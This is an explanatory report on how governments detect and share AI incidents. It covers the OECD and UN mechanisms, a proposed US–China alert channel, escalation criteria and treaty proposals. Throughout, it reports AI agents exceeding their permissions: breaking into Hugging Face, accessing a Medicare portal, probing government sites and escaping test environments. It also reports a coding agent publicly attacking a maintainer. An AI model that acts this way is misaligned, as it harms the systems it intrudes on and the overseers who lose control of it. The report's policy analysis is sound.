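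OpenAI also limited the review to 7 to 13 July. Its own technical report shows that agents had been exchanging messages since May, so the review left out relevant earlier activity. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post about the findings on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the terms and called for compulsory investigations of serious incidents, like those the National Transportation Safety Board carries out into American air crashes. The objection is fair, but a limited investigation by competent people is still much better than a company's word alone.

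Some investigators can look for evidence of incidents without asking permission. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found signs that AI agents had probed a US Education Department website and Library and Archives Canada. Officials in both countries reported no sign of compromise. Transluce also linked agents that had probed the Australian health institute and two American sites to OpenAI, which said that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Researchers can find such traces only where agents leave them in the open, but these findings can give governments some information without waiting for the company.

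Courts and parliaments can demand more information, but they start late. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after the company's public statement, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit may make internal documents public, but its claims are so far unproven.

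Australia's parliament moved faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to its AI committee on 6 October, but Altman stayed away (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The tabled emails came out on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. They detailed the government's own delays, which the Guardian had outlined in September.

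### Incidents that stayed secret

By 1 August 2026 at least three of the four events had happened, but only the Hugging Face break-in was public. Anyone counting serious AI incidents from public reports that day would have missed the British test, which AISI had detected four days earlier, and the Medicare access, which had happened six weeks earlier and which OpenAI may not yet have found.

The same problem affects any count made now. The four publicised cases could be all of the serious incidents or only a tenth of them. They also make disclosure look faster than it is, because the average leaves out incidents that are still secret.

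There were other incidents, though many were presumably minor. METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude reached outside systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

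All four cases here involve OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Google and the Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents, or they may have searched less thoroughly or disclosed less of what they found, so these cases don't show that their models are safer. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise the ones that search their records and publish the results.

Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with the country's government systems. That is reassuring if the review was thorough, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it was. A company that never reviews its transcripts can truthfully tell a foreign government that it knows of no incident.

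## Does any international channel for AI incidents exist?

No international body is known to have the job of receiving confidential AI incident reports from governments, checking them and warning others. Several bodies do related work, but none can make a government answer questions about an incident. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. It would connect only those two governments, and there is no public sign that it is working yet.

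| Mechanism | What it receives | Takes confidential reports? | Can demand verification? | Can issue an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | News articles | No | No | Lists events already in the news |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nothing, since it is a form for others to use | Only if a government uses it that way | No | No |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies' answers about their safety practices | No, the OECD publishes the answers | No | No |
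| Network of government AI institutes | Members' test methods and results | No published procedure | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | Existing research | No published procedure | No | Publishes assessments, not emergency warnings |
| UN Global Dialogue | Statements from governments and others | No | No | No |
| US–China channel | Messages from either government | Presumably | Nothing announced | Warns one government only |

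### The OECD's monitor and its reporting form

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which went online in 2023, uses software to search news articles, group those about the same event and sort the events by type of harm. WHO scans unofficial sources in much the same way, but it can then press the government concerned for an answer. The OECD has no such right, so a ministry can ignore a letter from its staff.

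A monitor that depends on the news can't list an incident that is still secret, so it could not have listed the Medicare breach before 24 September, 97 days after the event.

The monitor is probably more useful for finding patterns. If chatbots in six countries give the same dangerous medical advice, six newspapers may each report one case. A shared database makes it easier to see that the cases are related.

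The common reporting framework that Perset and colleagues described in 2025 is a form that lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. Governments could use it to collect confidential reports, and those that did could compare their reports more easily. But it doesn't oblige anyone to send a completed form to the OECD or to another country. China is not one of the OECD's 38 members, so even a much stronger OECD system would leave out one of the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

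### What companies tell the G7

The G7's scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started in 2023 when it chaired this group of large industrial democracies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct under which AI developers should, among other things, work towards sharing information about incidents with each other and with governments.

Since February 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. One part of the questionnaire covers incident management, so readers can find out whether a company claims to have a procedure, but not what incidents it has had recently. An answer about OpenAI's procedures would not have informed Australia about the Medicare portal.

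### The network of government AI institutes

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes. China was not among the founders. The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Its members compare methods for testing models and run some tests jointly.

This network is probably the existing body best suited to sharing technical details, because its members employ people who can read an agent's logs. The British member is AISI, which had its own incident in July. The EU's member is the AI Office, which receives confidential reports from companies and may pass some of them to foreign regulators under suitable arrangements. But the members have not published any procedure for exchanging incident reports, and the network has no power to question a government or warn the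 public. If AISI did call its American counterpart in July or August, it did so bilaterally.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly assessment of the research on AI's opportunities and risks. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States cast one of the two votes against.

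The panel's task is to summarise existing evidence. Its mandate gives it no right to see confidential reports or question a government about a particular incident. The experts could describe an emerging danger in their next assessment, but that would be far too slow in an emergency.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a conference that first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face five days later. A minister could use such a meeting to announce an incident or complain about another country's silence, but the next one is not due until 2027, and nobody is responsible for taking reports in between.

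A government that wants to alert the whole world to a grave AI incident has one older option, the UN Security Council. Under the UN Charter, any member can bring the Council a situation that might endanger international peace, without permission from the country responsible. However, the Council has no technical staff to check the facts first, and the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

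### Channels for cyber incidents

Many AI incidents are also cyber incidents, and governments have ways to contact each other about those. In 2024 the UN opened a directory in which more than 100 states have listed diplomats and technical staff for other states to contact. National computer emergency teams have exchanged warnings for decades. So an Australian official who wanted to ask the US government about the Medicare portal could have found someone to contact.

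However, the directory is voluntary, and a state does not have to answer questions it receives. These contacts also exist to deal with attacks and disruption. If a model hid its activity from its developer but had not yet harmed anyone abroad, probably no one would think to use them.

### How the United States and China came to discuss a channel

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US president, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the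 Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

President Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks at their summit in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement did not mention incidents. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

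Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. At about the same time, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

Less than two weeks later, on 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The United States left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately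 say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

China's commerce ministry described that month's talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This arrangement helps because the trade negotiators meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But they are not AI specialists, and a tariff dispute could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

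### Two official versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its account late on the last night, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released its own the next day, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two accounts.

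| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text does not use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing, although a channel for superintelligence incidents, taken literally, would cover only systems far more capable than people.

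Neither text includes a promise to notify. The two countries agreed to establish a means of communication but did not settle when to use it. The Early Notification Convention, by contrast, obliges a country to report accidents that matter, though it is vague about which ones do.

Neither document is a treaty, so a future president could abandon the channel without breaking any law. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the statements that followed did little to change that.

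The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It doesn't explain how the military line and the AI channel would work together. If an AI agent broke into a military network, officials might lose time working out which to use.

### What Bessent promised, and what happened in Shenzhen

Bessent described the plan again in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later the channel was still under development (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

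His description goes further than the September texts. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. That would be a real notification system, but this is one side's account of what it expects, and China's public summary contains no such commitment.

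Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for an hour, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

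On the same day, Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. This makes it hard to imagine his administration supporting an AI equivalent of the WHO. It does not rule out a channel between two countries, and may even make one more attractive to him than a new international body.

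Back in Washington, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would be an important commitment if Beijing understands it the same way, but Xinhua's account includes only the general call for human control. The report of his remarks does not mention the incident channel.

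It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, and no public report of it seems to have appeared since. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural occasion to announce details.

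### Missing thresholds, staff and duties to respond

Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel, said who will staff it, or explained what the recipient must do after an alert. They may have settled some of this in private. A secret threshold could work between two governments, but companies would not know which incidents to pass on.

The public hints about the threshold are not quite consistent. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The official texts refer only to "incidents". If an American hospital's AI system gave twelve patients a fatal dose of a drug, the incident would be serious but would not threaten China's security. A Chinese hospital using the same system would still want to know about it.

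The words "its own models" are also hard to apply to models whose weights are public. Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their best models, so people can run them anywhere without telling the developer. If a gang in a third country used one to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might not know about it, and could reasonably say that the incident was not China's to report.

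Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or on how the recipient should react.

The Cold War example supports him. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials on both sides knew what a detonation was, but AI has no equally obvious event. A rule could still start with something narrow, such as a company's agents entering a network in the other country without permission.

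### Accidents that look like attacks

The main argument for the channel is that one country could mistake the other's accident for an attack. An AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into a foreign power company leaves much the same traces as a government hacker. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has similarly warned that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation.

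Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at the centre, told Lim and Kok that this could become the first US–China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He thinks the two governments need only recognise that they share some vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. Named contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents would help them establish facts and intentions early.

A message calling an incident an accident can still be useful, even though a government that had really launched an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents from China break into American power companies 100 times, and that half of the break-ins are accidents and half are attacks. Beijing sends a warning after 40 of the 50 accidents, and falsely reports an accident after 20 of the 50 attacks.

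| | Beijing sends a warning | Beijing says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 40 | 10 |
| Attacks | 20 | 30 |

Before any message, American officials should consider an attack as likely as an accident. After a warning, the chance of an attack falls to 20 in 60, or 33%, so the warning is useful even though Beijing lies fairly often. If Beijing sent warnings equally often for attacks and accidents, the chance of an attack would stay at 50% after a warning.

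Silence also becomes more alarming once a channel exists. In this example, the chance of an attack rises to 30 in 40, or 75%, if no warning comes. That is fine when the silence is deliberate, but dangerous when Beijing says nothing because the company has not told it about the accident.

A warning would be more convincing from a caller who can name the servers involved and help shut down the agents than from one who only apologises. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could slow it down.

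Some supporters hope for more than crisis calls. In ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thought both governments had a motive to manage a cross-border crisis well. Joint monitoring seems a long way off, since neither government has publicly agreed to send the other any reports.

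### Earlier hotlines that nobody answered

Direct lines between the United States and China have had a poor record. The two countries agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, killing three people, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. The US ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to take his calls. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link between them. But in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

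Belgrade is the most relevant of these cases, because the Americans were trying to explain their own accident, which is what the new channel is supposed to make possible. The Chinese government rejected the explanation when it did arrive. A working telephone would not have solved either problem. Chinese officials probably could not speak before their leaders had decided what to say, and the leaders had little wish to sound understanding while crowds were attacking the US embassy in Beijing.

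Phone calls have sometimes worked. Intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so in October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. But nobody had been killed, and the two men had spoken before.

Perhaps the closest technical precedent is the cyber hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2015, as part of a dialogue about cybercrime that lapsed within a few years. There is little public evidence about whether anyone used it in an emergency.

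Regular meetings have a better record than emergency phones. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue on AI and cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which US and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that the two countries can keep such talks going when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in the talks. Even so, China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

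Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, called the AI channel a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily achieve, but doubted whether they would use it effectively. That seems about right. The channel takes very little to set up, and officials who have talked every few months are more likely to answer when something goes wrong. Still, it would be unwise for either government to plan on the other answering.

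### Whether the governments would know in time

Harjani also noted that the plan leaves out the private sector. This may be a more serious weakness than the distrust, because companies run the models and usually learn of an incident first.

China is better prepared in this respect. Reports of the most serious cybersecurity incidents should reach Beijing within about five hours. The US government has no comparable right to receive reports from AI companies, and California does not have to pass on the ones it receives.

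In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents broke in on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to them until 20 July. Had the victim been a Chinese company, Washington probably could not have warned Beijing before then, even if OpenAI had told the White House immediately. For nine days, Chinese investigators would have seen an intrusion from American systems and received no warning through the channel. That silence might have made them more suspicious than if no channel had existed.

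Beijing could also use the line to ask what was going on, as WHO does when it requests verification. Nothing published so far obliges either government to answer or even acknowledge such a question. An honest reply of "we don't know yet" within a few hours would be of some use and would require little of the sender.

### One other government, not the world

A message on this channel would go from one government to the other. That makes the channel more like the agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear weapons accidents than like WHO or the IAEA. The IAEA must forward the first report of a nuclear accident to all its members. The American and Chinese statements don't require either country to tell a third country, any international body or the public.

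Washington could choose to tell its allies about a Chinese warning, and Beijing could publish an American one. But either would be taking a risk, because a government whose confidential warnings become public will probably send fewer of them.

Companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable models, so the channel could carry the first official report of many of the worst incidents. But it leaves out almost every other country that those incidents might harm. If a Chinese company's agents damaged a port in Indonesia, China could tell only the United States, or no one, without breaking the agreement.

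The channel would have done little for the countries affected by the incidents of 2026. Australia is not part of it, so Canberra would not have received a warning about the Medicare portal that way. The British test took place at a national institute that is also outside the channel. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, since Chinese developers publish models there too, but OpenAI announced its part the day after making the connection, so a private warning would have reached Beijing at most a day earlier. A private warning about the cryptographic weaknesses could have given another government a real head start, but those are the findings Washington would have been least willing to share with Beijing.

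## What international alert systems for AI have been proposed?

Nobody appears to have published a full design for an AI version of the International Health Regulations or the Early Notification Convention. The most detailed proposal covers only how to decide which incidents should be reported outside the country where they happened. Others describe a communication line between the US and Chinese governments, or treaties that aim mainly to stop companies from building dangerous systems. None of these proposals expressly lets an international body make an incident public against a government's wishes.

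### Eight criteria for going international

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose escalation criteria, the rules that decide when an incident must pass from national to international level. They began with 27 candidate considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as health, finance and aviation, and kept eight. Whoever assesses an incident takes them in order:

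1. Did AI help cause the incident? If not, discard it. If the evidence is unclear, keep the case open and investigate.
2. Is the AI system in scope?
3. Does one of three immediate triggers apply? If so, escalate at once.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels? If so, escalate.
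6. Do countries need to work together to contain the harm or respond to its spread? If so, escalate, or in milder cases send an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have caused severe harm, through a failure that might also affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. If not, discard it.

Escalation starts an international response. An alert gives other countries information or help rather than warning the public. A discarded incident may still need attention from the developer or national authorities.

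For the fourth criterion, incidents count as related only if they share a cause and happen close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for a similar way of using different systems. The window is 90 days when different models independently develop the same bad behaviour, because such patterns take longer to notice. The EU's rules for financial companies use a six-month window.

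For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues define D as the share of the change from the earlier state that cannot be reversed, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). They estimate total damage as (C × N × D) + R, where C is the cost per victim, N is the number of victims and R is the cost of reaching a new normal. Suppose a faulty system corrupts records at 1,000 clinics, at a cost of $20,000 each, and rebuilding costs $2 million. The total is $4 million if a tenth of the damage is permanent and $20 million if nine tenths is.

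Nobody knows D early on, so assessors use the worst value that fits the evidence, which is sensible when a delay could make things worse. But the criterion depends only on whether any part of the harm is irreversible and whether it matters abroad, so a small permanent loss can count as much as a large one.

### The idea taken from smallpox

The three immediate triggers resemble the health rules under which a single case of smallpox is always notifiable. They apply when:

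- a model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has stolen the weights of a model that could greatly increase the risk of misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained;
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

Gomez and colleagues argue that nobody has to wait for a death or a damaged building when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. For example, a company may know that thieves have its model without ever learning what they do with it.

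The comparison with smallpox is imperfect because a laboratory can test for smallpox, while someone has to judge whether a stolen model gives criminals a "significant uplift". The company that lost the model would probably make that judgement first.

The framework also follows the health rules in ignoring intent, so an AI incident can qualify whether it is an accident or an attack. This saves time, because people can rarely establish intent in the first hours.

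Gomez and colleagues also propose copying the health system's annual self-assessments, in which countries use 35 indicators to assess their own ability to handle outbreaks. No equivalent exists for AI, so someone deciding whether Peru needs help with an incident would have to guess what Peru can do.

### Grok's images, step by step

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour.

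The incident meets the first criterion because Grok made the images, and nothing puts it out of scope. None of the three immediate triggers applies. Assessors treat the images as one cluster because the same model produced them within days of each other. The harm falls into recognised categories, such as privacy.

The severity score is harder to determine because Gomez and colleagues give two accounts of why the cluster escalated at this point. In one passage, they say the combined harm was severe enough. In another, they say the cluster reached only level 3 in every category and escalated because the harm had crossed borders. In the second account, which is more detailed, they also explain that the scale has no good measure for distress or loss of dignity and does not rate harm to children as worse than the same harm to adults.

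On that account, the incident escalates because of the sixth criterion. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which is good evidence of harm in more than one country. Those regulators already knew about the incident, so escalation would have told them little, though it might have helped them work together.

The sixth criterion also seems too easy to meet. Read literally, it covers any confirmed harm in two or more countries, however small. If a travel company's chatbot overcharged a few customers in France and Belgium by €20, the incident would trigger an international response. Requiring a minimum level of harm would fix this.

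### Ten incidents and their outcomes

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok made sexualised images without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated material | Escalate |
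| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
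| OpenAI did not tell police about a user's violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |

The near-miss criterion is most useful in cases like Moltbook. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and could see about 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on users' behalf. They reported the flaw responsibly, and the exposure ended within hours. Little harm resulted, but a criminal could have done much more with the same access, and other platforms for agents might have similar flaws.

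The Canadian case was discarded because AI did not cause the shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversations, so the company might have been able to warn someone, but the framework does not cover failures to warn.

Some other results do not fit the written rules well. The second criterion excludes no field of use, yet the Israeli case was discarded as military. The ricin case was discarded although unclear cases should stay open under the first criterion. The two Russian cases overlap because the second is also one of the incidents grouped in the first, so the test had slightly fewer than ten independent cases.

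Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They recommend exercises with people from different organisations, which would help because the designers chose the incidents, applied their own criteria and judged the results themselves. No independent group scored the same cases, so the test cannot show how often the framework would miss an emergency or raise a false alarm.

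All ten incidents were also already public, so the test is little evidence of how the criteria would work for confidential reports, where the people who could assess an incident often have never heard of it. For instance, OpenAI had recorded the Medicare access by 12 August, but better criteria would not have helped Australia unless someone had been required to apply them by a set date.

### Four faults in existing laws

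Gomez and colleagues used the same exercise to look for weaknesses in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They found four.

Many legal reporting requirements apply only once harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, so it may report the theft too late or not at all. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice handles theft better, but a company may mention near misses only in its periodic updates or final report on another serious incident, so the AI Office may learn of them late.

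Both laws also require each incident to be assessed separately, with no rule for adding up many small incidents that have the same cause. Large online platforms in the EU must assess their risks every year, which might reveal a pattern, but far too late if the harm is growing hourly.

Some thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can test quickly. The AI Act, for example, counts an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. An engineer on a night shift cannot work out which obligations apply and whether a court would find a breach. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable signs in advance.

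The last fault concerns continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not prove that ChatGPT caused their condition. But if ChatGPT contributes, the harm has no starting date and occurs in many countries, so a rule requiring an alert for cross-border harm would keep one in force permanently. Excluding this harm from the rule would mean missing any worsening of it.

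Banks handle fraud by setting a normal level of losses and reacting when losses rise above it. An AI regulator could do the same. If it set the normal level at 560,000 users and the tolerance at 10% (an invented figure), a company would report once the number passed 616,000. The regulator would first need comparable figures. Anthropic instead measures conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000.

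I think the first fault matters most for international warnings, because it delays the very reports that other countries could still act on.

### Who would see the pattern

The framework assumes that most incidents will come to light through AI developers and public incident databases. It therefore includes unofficial sources, though the databases rely heavily on English-language news. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the Russian influence campaigns, which produced no signal in any developer's systems.

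A company can't tell on its own whether a failure in its model is also appearing elsewhere. Gomez and Machado suggest in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that companies could start by sharing combined figures on the patterns they see, which would improve detection before a full data-exchange system exists.

The framework does not specify which institution would apply the criteria, what powers it would have or when it would inform the public. These are large gaps, but it is reasonable to work out which incidents matter before designing an agency to handle them.

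### A civilian line between Washington and Beijing

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Elmgren and Koh published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They provisionally recommended a formal but voluntary channel, with no enforceable duties, through which the two governments could tell each other about urgent AI incidents. They chose the word "notification" because "reporting" sounded too much like regulation.

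The governments would use this channel only for a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and endangers life or property so seriously that an urgent, large-scale response is needed. Slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, would not count. The governments would use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state, and would not use this one to assign blame or exchange intelligence.

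Under this definition, the Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified, and the Medicare access almost certainly would not. Under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, the break-in might at least have led to an alert, since other companies run similar agents. But a narrow trigger has an advantage, because officials will probably take a yearly message more seriously than a daily one.

Hostile acts are hard to exclude because the government affected may not know whether an incident was an attack. If AI agents escape in one country and hack a power company in another, the first government may know that it did not order an attack, so it can send a message. The second government does not know this, and may decide that the incident belongs in another channel just when asking a question would be most useful.

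Elmgren and Koh suggest civilian agencies as hosts because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. The US State Department could lead, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from the main US developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. Existing hotlines lack AI specialists and can be slow. A call on the Defense Telephone Link, for example, requires 48 hours' notice.

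They would also keep the channel in regular use between emergencies, drawing on a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. The same officials could do both, so they would already know each other when a serious message arrived.

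Writing for IAPS, Godek and Elmgren later proposed a broader dialogue. Besides agreeing on notification procedures, the two countries would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely and review incidents together. Industry representatives would sit in some of the working groups, which might help because companies usually learn of incidents first. The joint review is a valuable addition because early messages are often wrong and need correcting.

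After the two governments agreed in principle to set up a channel, IAPS published another memo, *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification*. It recommends using a standard text template instead of having officials explain a technical failure by phone. It also covers whom to notify and gives examples of when to use the channel.

In July a commentary from Brookings argued for a less formal approach, in which the talks would remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiated commitments, and would not cover export controls or access to American models. Such talks would be easier to start and harder for either side to use as leverage. But without an agreed procedure, an official with urgent news would still have to decide whom to call and what to say.

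None of these designs provides for telling the public or a third country. IAPS does leave room for more countries to join later.

### What the treaty proposals would do about incidents

Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2025 paper for AI development above a certain amount of computing power. Companies would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

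These audits would be much stronger than a duty to report, since the institutes could stop a project before anything went wrong. But a company could pass an audit in March and lose control of an agent in April, so the treaty would need a separate reporting rule to warn other countries quickly.

In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. Under a framework convention, governments agree on general aims first and add detailed protocols later, as they did with climate change. An incident protocol would fit well into this structure, but until governments wrote one, it would be unclear who had to report what. The Early Notification Convention took five months partly because it dealt only with nuclear accidents.

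The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban the largest training runs and create an international technical body to check that countries comply. That body could use intelligence from member governments and seek an inspection if it suspected a hidden project. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers.

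MIRI's draft therefore goes further than the nuclear convention on unofficial sources. But it is designed to catch violations, and an accident may not involve one. If a permitted model shut down hospital computers in three countries, the draft's inspection rules might not apply.

### The closest call for a WHO or IAEA model

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General appointed, came closest to asking for a system like those for health and nuclear safety. In its interim report of December 2023, the body listed monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses among the tasks of future AI institutions. It suggested that reporting could draw on the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and WHO's on disease surveillance. The report did not include a draft rule or a deadline.

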